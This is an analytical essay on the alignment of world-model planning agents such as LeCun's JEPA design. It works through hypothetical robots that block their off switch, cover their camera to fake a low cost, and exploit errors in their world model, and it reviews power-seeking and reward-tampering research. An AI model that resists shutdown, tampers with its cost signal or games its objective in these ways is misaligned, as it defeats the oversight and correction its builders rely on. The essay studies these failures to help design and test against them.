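Suppose the kitchen robot's table holds eight items: six plates, a wine glass and a mug. The planner looks one minute ahead, and the cost is the number of items left on the table plus $w$ for each broken glass. The robot's world model correctly predicts the results of three plans.

| Plan | Items left | Glasses broken | Cost, $w=0$ | Cost, $w=1$ | Cost, $w=5$ |
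|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything off quickly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Load the rack carefully | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Put everything on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $w=0$, the cost counts only items on the table, so the quick sweep has a cost of 0 and careful loading has a cost of 2. Careful loading would finish in the minute after the planning horizon ends. A longer horizon would help only a little, because both plans would then leave an empty table and have a cost of 0, so the planner would not favor the one that keeps the glass intact.

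With a penalty for breakage, the planner chooses careful loading over sweeping once $w$ is above 2. At $w=1$ the penalty is too small to change that choice. Even at $w=5$ other gains can outweigh the penalty, so the planner would break a glass to get six more items off the table in time.

The third plan leaves crockery on the floor, where someone could trip over it. Neither term penalizes this, so no choice of weights can make careful loading score better. The configurator in LeCun's design can't fix the problem by adjusting $w$, because the objective has no term for items on the floor. The builder can add one, but the search may then find a fourth plan with a different flaw that the objective doesn't penalize.

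Each term also depends on what the robot can detect. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds much worse. The two are the same in practice, because the code can only respond to lies that something detects. Likewise, a penalty for broken glasses only penalizes breakage that shows up in the latent state.

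### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI at Astera, wrote the most detailed critique of LeCun's objective, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He agrees with LeCun that powerful AI may well take this form, but argues that nobody knows of an intrinsic cost that would give strong reason to expect a very capable agent with this design to be controllable or kind.

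Drives such as hunger and curiosity could give a capable agent reasons to resist human control. Byrnes argues that leaving them out isn't enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even an ordinary goal like designing a better solar cell creates similar reasons to resist.

The social drives are supposed to counteract this. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how a builder would implement them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

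- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively. The builder freezes this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and adds it as a term of the intrinsic cost, so that a higher score lowers the cost.

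A simple score adds the first four ratings and subtracts the fifth. A pleasant family dinner might get 9, 7, 10 and 3, with 1 for pain, for a total of 28. Byrnes's counterexample is an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they constantly praise it in their delirium. That could score 10 on every positive question and 1 for pain, for a total of 39. Each rating might be a fair answer to its question, but the total would still rank drugging people above the dinner.

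Byrnes presents the heroin case as one example from an enormous class of bad outcomes that such a score would favour. In the comments he claims that the intrinsic cost sketched in LeCun's paper would almost certainly produce agents that want to kill people. He separately claims that nobody has a proposal good enough to give strong reason to think otherwise. This second claim has much better support, because the first depends on a guess about how the cost would be implemented and on abilities far beyond those of any current planning agent. Byrnes himself says it is easy to think of ways to make the sketch less bad.

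### Why search makes the errors worse

Better questions would improve the score, but the classifier and the critic would still have to generalise beyond their training data. The classifier learns from frames that people have labelled, but the agent will later meet or create scenes quite unlike them. The critic learns from costs the agent has recorded, but the planner uses it to judge plans nobody has tried. Networks often make mistakes out of distribution, and because the planner searches for the lowest cost, it can choose a plan whose cost has been underestimated.

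Suppose the critic badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a thousand. An agent that picked plans at random would choose one of these plans 0.1% of the time. LeWorldModel compares up to 9,000 candidates for each plan it carries out. If these were independent draws, about nine would have the error, and the chance that none did would be about one in 8,000. If the error is large enough to put a plan at the top of the ranking, the planner would choose one of those nine almost every time. This is why Byrnes calls the problem adversarial, with the agent as the adversary.

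His example for the classifier is an agent that gets good scores from films of happy people. It then makes its own films and discovers that certain odd textures raise the score further. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes points to a similar effect in Google's 2015 "Inceptionism" pictures, which people produced by adjusting an image until an image classifier's output was as high as possible. The results were bizarre, and without a constraint to keep neighbouring pixels similar, they look like static. A robot can't set the pixels of its own camera image one by one, which makes the classifier harder to fool, but it could put a screen in front of the camera.

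After the agent carries out a plan, it records the actual intrinsic cost, so the critic can learn from its mistake, whereas the frozen classifier continues to reward the odd textures. But the critic's correction may come too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward, as Byrnes observes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

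Optimisers found such loopholes long before anyone built a capable planning agent. Byrnes retells a case that Lehman and colleagues reported in 2018, in which a student used simulated evolution to produce programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. The objective was to win, and it didn't specify that the opponent should still be running. Simulated evolution and planning with a world model are different methods, but both select for a score regardless of how it was achieved.

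Developers normally deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the objective and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will for some time. If a kitchen robot puts plates on the floor, for example, its builders will see it happen. But he expects the method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

### Replies to Byrnes

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes's post in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). He adds an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. The controller records how much the social terms and the practical terms (energy, resources and so on) usually contribute to plans at each level. Practical terms normally dominate in the details of an arm movement, while a plan for the whole day should depend largely on whether people end up happy. If a plan depends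 unusually heavily on practical terms, or the situation is entirely new, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level.

This could catch some errors, but it relies on the social terms already being right. A plan that exploits the Prosociality Score Model would look extremely altruistic, and only the alarm for new situations might catch it. Leventov admits that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it, and adds that current methods of aligning language models aren't provably safe either.

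He also proposes extra critic components that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. He acknowledges that this is difficult, since people disagree about these subjects and a network might not learn them from examples. Byrnes answered that disagreement was not the main obstacle, because he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion mattered.

A better reason for optimism is that people often care about each other, even though, in Byrnes's view, the human brain also chooses actions by reinforcement learning and search. *Reward Function Design* (2025), another of his posts, says human social instincts seem to prove that a suitable reward function exists. In the comments of the 2023 post, he guesses that the brain's version would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but says nobody knows what they are.

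Byrnes doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, among humans, at human speed. Developers also can't repeat the evolution that produced it. He cites an estimate that evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times would take.

In fairness, LeCun was also publishing a sketch. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which previewed the paper, says that how to train the critic and build the configurator had still to be worked out. The paper is vague about much else, so its vague passage on kindness is unsurprising. Byrnes replies that this gap is different, because a research programme that solves everything else first would produce powerful agents with no concern for people. That is a reason to solve this problem before such agents exist, but a weak argument against building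 a robot that clears tables, because its builder can list the likely harms and watch for the rest.

LeCun did not reply in the discussion under Byrnes's post. The closest thing to an answer in his work is the guardrail objective, a cost function that rules out unsafe plans. Safety terms of this kind already appear in the 2022 paper. A guardrail can forbid a list of harms without making the agent kind, but somebody still has to write it, so Byrnes's question about the code applies to it too.

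### Byrnes's later work on reward functions

Byrnes has since extended the argument to reinforcement learning agents in general. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so most of the argument carries over. His 2025 post responds to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had proposed a reward that adapts to its user. If someone asks to get fitter, a network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a reward, then revise the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Silver hopes that a system that began to cause distress would change its behavior.

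In response, Byrnes lists strategies that would score well under such a reward. The agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's approval, the agent could threaten the user to get it. Adjusting the mixture does not help if every mixture rewards something dangerous, and he compares the set of possible rewards to a 100-dimensional snake pit. The kitchen table example has the same problem in two dimensions, because crockery on the floor is not penalized at any weight.

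Byrnes makes his most constructive proposals in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). One candidate drive, Sympathy Reward, raises the agent's reward when it thinks that someone it regards as a friend is feeling pleasure, and lowers it when it thinks the friend is suffering. He thinks this drive alone leads back to the heroin drips, so he adds Approval Reward, which responds to what other people feel when they think about the agent. He argues that in humans this develops into pride in being honest and helpful, and into respect for what others want.

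Byrnes is unsure whether the combination would work. An agent might extend its sympathy to teddy bears or withhold it from people. An agent that is honest for fear of being caught might also stop being honest if it were clever enough never to be caught. He argues both sides of that last question in a dialogue with himself, where the optimist replies that people can take pride in a virtue even when nobody is watching. Neither drive is ready for a builder to use, because both assume an agent that can represent what another person is feeling, and LeWorldModel has trouble representing how a cube is rotated.

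### Pointing a cost at a latent variable

Even a simple term such as "broken glass" is harder to write for a learned world model than for a hand-made simulator. A simulator has a variable for whether the glass is intact, while a JEPA has a list of unlabelled numbers that it learned because they were useful for prediction.

The usual solution is to collect labelled examples and train a small network, called a probe, to read the property from the latent state. The agent can then use the probe's output as a cost. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post suggested adding such a classifier for human feelings on top of a video predictor, and Byrnes agreed this was standard practice. He thinks reading latent states instead of pixels might reduce the classifier's errors on new scenes but wouldn't eliminate them.

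Labelling may become harder, however, because a latent state can reflect which aspect of a scene the agent is representing as well as the scene itself. Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels physically well but is distressed. The right label depends on whether the state represents the person's physical wellbeing or their distress, and a human looking at the video can't tell which.

There is a further difficulty if the world model continues to learn. LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, but the latent states it reads are not, and Byrnes wrote that he was confused about how this was supposed to work. The mathematics supports his worry. Let $Q$ be any rotation or reordering of the latent numbers. Suppose the encoder begins to output $Qz$ where it used to output $z$, and the predictor changes to match. The prediction error stays exactly the same, because rotating or reordering two points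 does not change the distance between them:

$$\lVert Q\hat z - Qz^{+} \rVert = \lVert \hat z - z^{+} \rVert.$$

LeWorldModel's second training term also doesn't favour either version, because the bell-shaped distribution it encourages has the same shape in every direction.

Suppose a latent state has two numbers, the first tracking items on the table and the second tracking broken glass. The builder sets the safety cost to always be five times the second number. Retraining then swaps the two numbers. The world model predicts as well as before, but the safety cost now rises by 5 for each item on the table and no longer depends on broken glass. Small updates to an existing model would normally cause gradual drift rather than a sudden swap, but training from scratch could produce any arrangement.

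Goal pictures avoid this problem. If the builder encodes the photograph again with the new encoder, the encoded picture and the predicted state rotate together, so the distance between them doesn't change. However, the overall distance can't measure one property separately, such as whether the glass is intact.

A builder who wants a cost for a specific property can freeze the encoder, as the Meta team did for V-JEPA 2-AC. The probe then keeps its meaning, but the agent cannot learn to perceive anything new. The builder can instead retrain the probe after each update, but this requires new labels and means the intrinsic cost is no longer fixed. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Leventov suggested slowing the world model's learning until people and safety components could keep up. He thought the most abstract levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. This would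 severely limit an agent meant to do science, but a kitchen robot could reasonably receive updates only between product versions, with every probe tested before release.

Those tests should use predicted latent states as well as states encoded from observations, because the planner applies the cost to its predictions. A probe that detects broken glass in an encoded camera frame may miss it in a predicted state.

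### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

A user can tell a language model to clear the table without breaking anything, and the instruction covers every glass, mug and vase without listing them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that specification failures will return in the next kind of AI because its reward functions are written in code rather than natural language. Developers can have a language model write that code, but the planner will still minimise whatever the code calculates.

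A smarter agent might well work out what its builder meant, but Byrnes points out that this wouldn't change its choices, because no step of the search refers to the builder's intent. If the world model can predict that the owner will be upset about the glass, the prediction affects the plan only if the objective includes a penalty for upset owners.

Byrnes's 2025 post illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive. A planner has no such pull unless its builder supplies one.

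A language model, by contrast, learns to do what people do directly from its training data, without needing a separate goal of imitating them. When the next word in a document is "sorry", training makes the model more likely to output "sorry" in that context. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder learned from internet video, which presumably shows many people carrying full cups upright. This may help the system represent cups and predict what happens to them, but it gives the planner no preference for keeping them upright.

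Byrnes therefore worries much less about today's language models than about agents that choose actions by reinforcement learning or search, and in 2026 he still held that imitation explains most of what language models do. Evidence from RL-trained models weakens this contrast. The models that Tang and colleagues tested often took risks that they could recognise as risks, so they too could know a norm without following it. A commenter on Byrnes's call for a field of reward design argued that pretraining produces a range of possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. On that view, developers of language models also have to get a reward right. But they start from a model that already has some tendency to follow human norms, and the builder of a planner does not.

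The planner's builder does have the advantage of working with separate components. In the comments under his 2023 post, Byrnes says that he can assume such an agent has one data structure for the world model and another for the critic. The builder may not be able to interpret the numbers in either one, but knows where each is, what it does and how training updates it. Another commenter objected that the labels may be misleading, since some planning and some evaluation could end up in the wrong component. The advantage is clearer when the builder writes the cost directly, since they can then correct it without changing the world model.

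## Checking whether the agent will protect itself or tamper with its cost signal

A builder can correct a written cost function only if the agent allows it. A planner may have a reason to prevent the correction even if its objective doesn't include its own survival. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping one's objective unchanged, help achieve almost any final goal.

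The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun in a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will interfere. The robot would press it even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

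### When blocking the off switch pays

Suppose the kitchen robot now works in a restaurant, where dirty dishes never run out. It clears one item a minute, and at the start of each minute there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. It can also spend its first minute blocking the switch. The objective counts items cleared within a horizon of $H$ minutes and nothing else. The expected totals are

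$$\text{leave the switch: } \sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.99^t, \qquad \text{block it first: } 0.99\,(H-1).$$

| Horizon | Leave the switch | Block it first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.85 | 3.96 |
| 15 minutes | 13.85 | 13.86 |
| 60 minutes | 44.8 | 58.4 |

With a horizon of up to 14 minutes, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. From 15 minutes on, it does better by blocking the switch, although its cost function is the same. For the robot to plan this, its world model must also have learned that people use the switch and that a blocked switch doesn't work. A penalty for touching the switch would prevent the blocking, but it would have to be worth more than 13.6 items at a horizon of an hour, and more at longer horizons.

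LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Limiting the task does reduce the incentive for self-protection. With only eight items to clear and no deadline, blocking the switch raises the expected total from 7.65 to 7.92, so a small penalty is enough to prevent it. With a deadline of eight minutes, blocking the switch doesn't raise the expected total.

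However, the agent in LeCun's later design minimises its intrinsic cost over the long run, so its work is never finished. Byrnes considers three of the cost's terms. A hunger term, which rises as the battery runs down, gives a robot a reason to secure a power supply that doesn't depend on anyone's permission. A pain term gives it a reason to control people who might damage it, and a curiosity term gives it a reason to get free of people who keep it on dull work. Meta AI's 2022 account of the design lists damage to the agent among the intrinsic costs, so some of the self-protection would be built in directly.

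A hunger term is still useful, because a robot that ignores its battery will run out of power. But the builder can instead use an ordinary rule outside the objective to make the robot return to a charger, so that the planner has nothing to gain from controlling the power supply.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent sees which state it is in and always acts optimally. They define the power of a state $s$ as

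$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

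The main theorems describe what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most ways of redistributing the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can move to any of ten states and stay there, and one of the ten is shutdown. If the ten rewards all differ, only a tenth of the ways to assign them give shutdown the highest reward. In the other nine-tenths, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, which also covers environments with chance events. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

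Real planners are not optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to a wide range of decision procedures that can be retargeted to different outcomes. A planner with a replaceable cost function is attractive mainly because it is easy to retarget.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, the conclusion people often want from the theorems. Second, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland. Either this replacement is an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Third, he argues that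 what an agent would do if its rewards were rearranged tells us little about what it will actually do. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have had the opposite values and robbed her, but this doesn't make robbery likely.

The last objection is the strongest, and Turner and colleagues concede part of it. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the rearrangements are not equally likely. The objection matters less to a builder who has the cost function, because the builder can calculate whether that function favours blocking the switch, as in the restaurant example, without relying on a claim about most cost functions.

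Thorstad's general optimism also applies poorly to planners. He accepts that rewards could be badly wrong if people had to hard-code them as formulas, and a planner's cost is a hard-coded formula. He expects advanced agents to understand instructions and morality much as language models do. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o, given the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up research. But what language models say about a risk has turned out to be weak evidence of how they act.

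Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for most goals, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of situations by how much power the agent has. An agent content with nearly any outcome would most value the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that likes only a few outcomes would most value the power to bring those about. Knowing that an agent seeks power therefore helps most in predicting its behaviour when it has a good chance of gaining nearly complete control, since almost any goal favours that. A robot that loads dishwashers has no such chance, so its builder should worry about whether it will resist being switched off before worrying about whether it will try to take over the world.

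### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the opposing view in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Humans connect intelligence with dominance because they descend from primates for whom it was a route to status. But orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, and female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

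This is a good answer to the fear that a clever machine will want to rule simply because it is clever, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose robot has no drive except to fetch coffee. In the Facebook thread, LeCun added that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hard-wired ones, again citing orangutans. That may be true of animals, but a planner compares the total costs of plans. In the restaurant example, blocking the switch has no weight of its own in the objective, yet the robot still does it if the plan that includes it has the lowest total cost.

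Zador argued in the thread that killing people is a risky way to protect a coffee delivery, because people retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough not to care could just as well put a forcefield around its off switch. He is right about the risk, which shows that Russell's result depends on the downsides of each action. But a robot that uses a forcefield is still resisting shutdown, and Russell replied that this was one of the things researchers were trying to avoid.

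LeCun's better replies are about engineering. He said it would be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He also wanted a way to add terms when unforeseen behaviour appeared. Both measures would help the restaurant robot, as the penalty for touching the switch shows. But they are ways to outweigh an incentive that still exists, so the disagreement becomes whether builders will get the terms right. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that a 99.9% chance of getting them right might satisfy LeCun and Zador but might not satisfy Russell.

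### Clearing the table or covering the camera

An agent can also lower its cost by interfering with how the cost is measured. Suppose the kitchen robot's cost sensor counts the items visible in the camera image. There are eight items on the table, and the robot plans one minute ahead, which is enough time to clear six of them. That would lower the count to two, but draping a tea towel over the camera would lower it to zero.

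| Plan | Items on the table afterwards | Items the sensor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 2 | 2 |
| Cover the camera | 8 | 0 |

A planner that minimises the predicted sensor reading covers the camera, because the world model correctly predicts that this will bring the reading to zero. If the planner instead applies its current cost function to the predicted state of the table, it clears the dishes, because covering the camera would leave all eight on the table.

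Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the towel tampering with the reward function's input. They distinguish this from tampering with the function itself, such as by rewriting its code. In one of their grid worlds, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can also cover parts of its view with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

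*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a remedy for the input problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that agents rewarded through their observations would choose to use a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others. Bill Hibbard's agent instead infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, then computes utility from that model. If a robot built this way had seen eight items on the table, its model would still include all eight, in the same places, after a towel was put over the lens. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two small examples but doesn't prove that it works in general.

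A JEPA planner does not get this protection automatically, even though it computes its cost on latent states. Its predictor forecasts encoded camera frames, so if a plan involves covering the lens with a towel, it should predict the encoding of a dark frame. A dark frame probably looks nothing like the goal picture of an empty table, so covering the lens would do little to lower the cost. But holding a printed photograph of an empty table in front of the lens could bring the cost close to zero.

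Ruling this out requires a latent state that retains what the agent saw earlier. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track hidden facts only if later observations might reveal them. For example, retaining information about the plates can lower the model's prediction error only if the training data include lenses that someone covers and later uncovers.

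### Wrong beliefs and unwanted corrections

Applying the present cost function to predicted states also removes the reason to rewrite the function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. If a future version of the cost function assigned zero to everything, a planner that judges the future by today's version would gain nothing from installing it. In symbols, an agent at time $k$ replaces

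$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function in force at that time.

The agent may still resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another grid world, where the reward function starts out mistakenly rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can change the settings itself, or walk past a user who corrects them.

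| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever rewards it will receive | Changes the settings to pay for both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for later changes to that function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function, as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
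| By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An ordinary planner like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC behaves like the agent that ignores later changes. It scores each plan with its current cost function and assumes it will carry the plan out. It therefore has no reason to prevent an update to that function, as long as the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. It also has no reason to seek an update, so a robot with a faulty cost function keeps following it until somebody notices.

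Unlike an update, shutdown changes what the robot's actions achieve. If the world model has learned that actions do nothing after someone presses the off switch, the cost function penalizes every plan that ends in shutdown for the unfinished work. The same robot could accept a new cost function and still block its off switch, so a builder needs to test for both behaviors.

The agent that estimates the user's intentions comes closest to welcoming correction. But Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more, or ignore a correct update that it judges uninformative. Its designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, because the agent cannot learn this relationship from data alone.

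All of these designs can fail if the agent's beliefs are wrong. A robot that thinks the table is empty because a large tray hides the plates will stop working even if its cost function is perfect. The cost function must also read the agent's beliefs correctly, since the search can exploit a misreading like any other error in the cost. Everitt and colleagues say that their remedies address tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward.

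### What an immutable cost does and doesn't prevent

LeCun's 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". This is a good defense against one kind of tampering. If the cost is fixed in hardware that the agent cannot write to, the agent cannot replace it with a function that always returns zero.

The towel still works because it changes only the input to the fixed function. Any trick that makes a battery gauge show a full charge works for the same reason. The agent's behaviour can also drift while the intrinsic cost stays the same. Suppose a cloth accidentally falls over the lens, and the memory stores a low cost for the minutes that follow. The critic trains on those records and learns to predict low costs whenever a cloth hangs near the camera. Those predictions then push the planner towards creating such situations,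 and each success adds another misleading record.

Forbidding external modifications also prevents people from correcting the agent's objective directly. In the 2019 thread LeCun argued that AI would be easier to control than people because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function", and he listed updatable objectives among the points on which he hoped he and Russell agreed. The 2022 design, read literally, gives up that advantage and leaves corrections to the critic and the configurator. A builder would do better to use a cost that the agent cannot change but an authorised person can replace. The agent might still tamper with the cost through the update process. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one. They doubt that isolation or encryption would hold against increasingly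 capable agents, so they prefer designs that give the agent nothing to gain from tampering.

### Why today's robots settle little

The restaurant robot leaves its switch alone when it plans five minutes ahead, but blocks the switch when it plans an hour ahead. The horizon also matters in Turner and colleagues' model. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent's choice depends only on the reward of the next state, so if rewards are random it doesn't tend to prefer moves that keep more options open. The shutdown result holds for the opposite extreme, where the agent averages its reward over an unlimited future. The post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* (2022) lists how far ahead people let an agent plan among the choices that would decide whether deploying it is safe.

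Limiting the number of planned steps doesn't always keep the horizon short. With a critic, an agent that plans ten seconds ahead can behave as if it planned an hour ahead, so a builder who relies on a short horizon should check how far ahead the critic's training targets reach. Hierarchical planning would lengthen the horizon on purpose.

The planning robots of 2026 have shown no sign of trying to avoid being switched off, but they would behave the same way whether or not the instrumental argument is right. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC work on short tasks without a critic, and they would gain nothing in those tasks by staying on. LeCun made a similar point about AI in general in the 2019 thread. He said that systems of the time learned in advance and then carried out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not find new strategies for it, a limit that his own design removes.

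A more informative test would give the planner a simulated switch that people sometimes use, a cover for its camera, and enough training data to predict the effects of both. The builder could then lengthen the planning horizon step by step and record when a plan that blocks the switch or covers the lens first has the lowest cost. DeepMind's released code for the rocks-and-diamonds world offers a starting point.

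### The same question for language models

Pretraining on next-token prediction gives a language model no incentive to protect itself or tamper with its cost signal, because its outputs can't change the training text or keep the training run going. An agent that acts on the world can influence what it observes. In Ring and Orseau's analysis, as Hibbard reports it, even an agent rewarded only for correct predictions would use the delusion box to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. A language model can still write the part of a character who resists shutdown, and an agent built on it may act as that character would.

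Reinforcement learning brings back the incentive to tamper during training. A model that ends a test program early, so that failed tests look like passes, tampers with its reward in roughly the way that putting a towel over the camera tampers with a planner's cost. After training, though, an RL-trained language model normally computes no reward, so covering a sensor wouldn't lower any cost it is trying to minimize. If it tampers, it does so because of habits or aims that training left in its parameters, where a builder can't read them directly. A planner calculates its cost every time it acts, so it has an incentive to tamper for as long as it runs. But the builder can compare the cost of the tampering plan with that of the honest one before the robot moves.

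## Testing whether the planner exploits its model's errors

A builder who compares the cost of an honest plan with that of a tampering plan relies on the world model to predict the results of both plans correctly. But search can exploit the world model's errors, just as it exploits the critic's. In model exploitation, the planner chooses a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will go well. This can happen even if the cost function is perfect, and a more thorough search can make it worse.

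### Why search selects for error

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true cost of 10. The world model's predictions are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a formula for the expected extreme of a set of normal draws, which for 1,000 draws is about 3.24 standard deviations from the mean. The best-looking plan therefore has a predicted cost of about 10 − 2 × 3.24, or 3.5, but its actual cost when the robot carries it out is 10.

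If we add one plan whose true cost is 6, its predicted cost will be around 6, so it will usually beat 3.5 only if the model underestimates its cost too. The planner picks it only about 12% of the time.

| Plans that really cost 10 | Predicted cost of the best-looking one | Its real cost | Chance that the plan costing 6 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10 | 12% |
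| 10,000 | 2.3 | 10 | 4% |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this effect occurs in business decisions. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the option with the best estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. They recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. This makes the planner's forecast more accurate, but if all the plans had the same expected value beforehand and all the estimates are equally noisy, their order doesn't change and the planner picks the same plan.

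The example is hard on search, because only one plan is any better than the rest. If the real costs also vary with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 1,000 plans has a predicted cost of 0.8 and a real cost of 5.4 on average. Half of the apparent improvement is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed values and errors:

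$$\text{real share of the improvement} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{real value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{real value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

Under these assumptions, a longer search still finds better plans, but they are not as good as the model predicts. For plans to get worse, the model's errors must be larger or more one-sided for the unusual plans that a long search reaches. Neural networks may well make such errors, because unusual plans are rare in their training data.

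### An agent that cheated in its own dream

The best-known early case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model's predictions, which they called a dream.

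In early runs, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could sometimes put it out with certain movements. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could read the world model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

To make cheating harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, a setting that makes the predicted world more random.

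| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. Exploitation doesn't fully explain this, because at a temperature of 0.10 the imagined monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, leaving it nothing to dodge. Adding randomness made the tricks unreliable, but too much made the dream too hard to learn from. A temperature of 1.15 was the best of the five settings, which could be seen only from real-game scores because the worst agent had the highest dream score.

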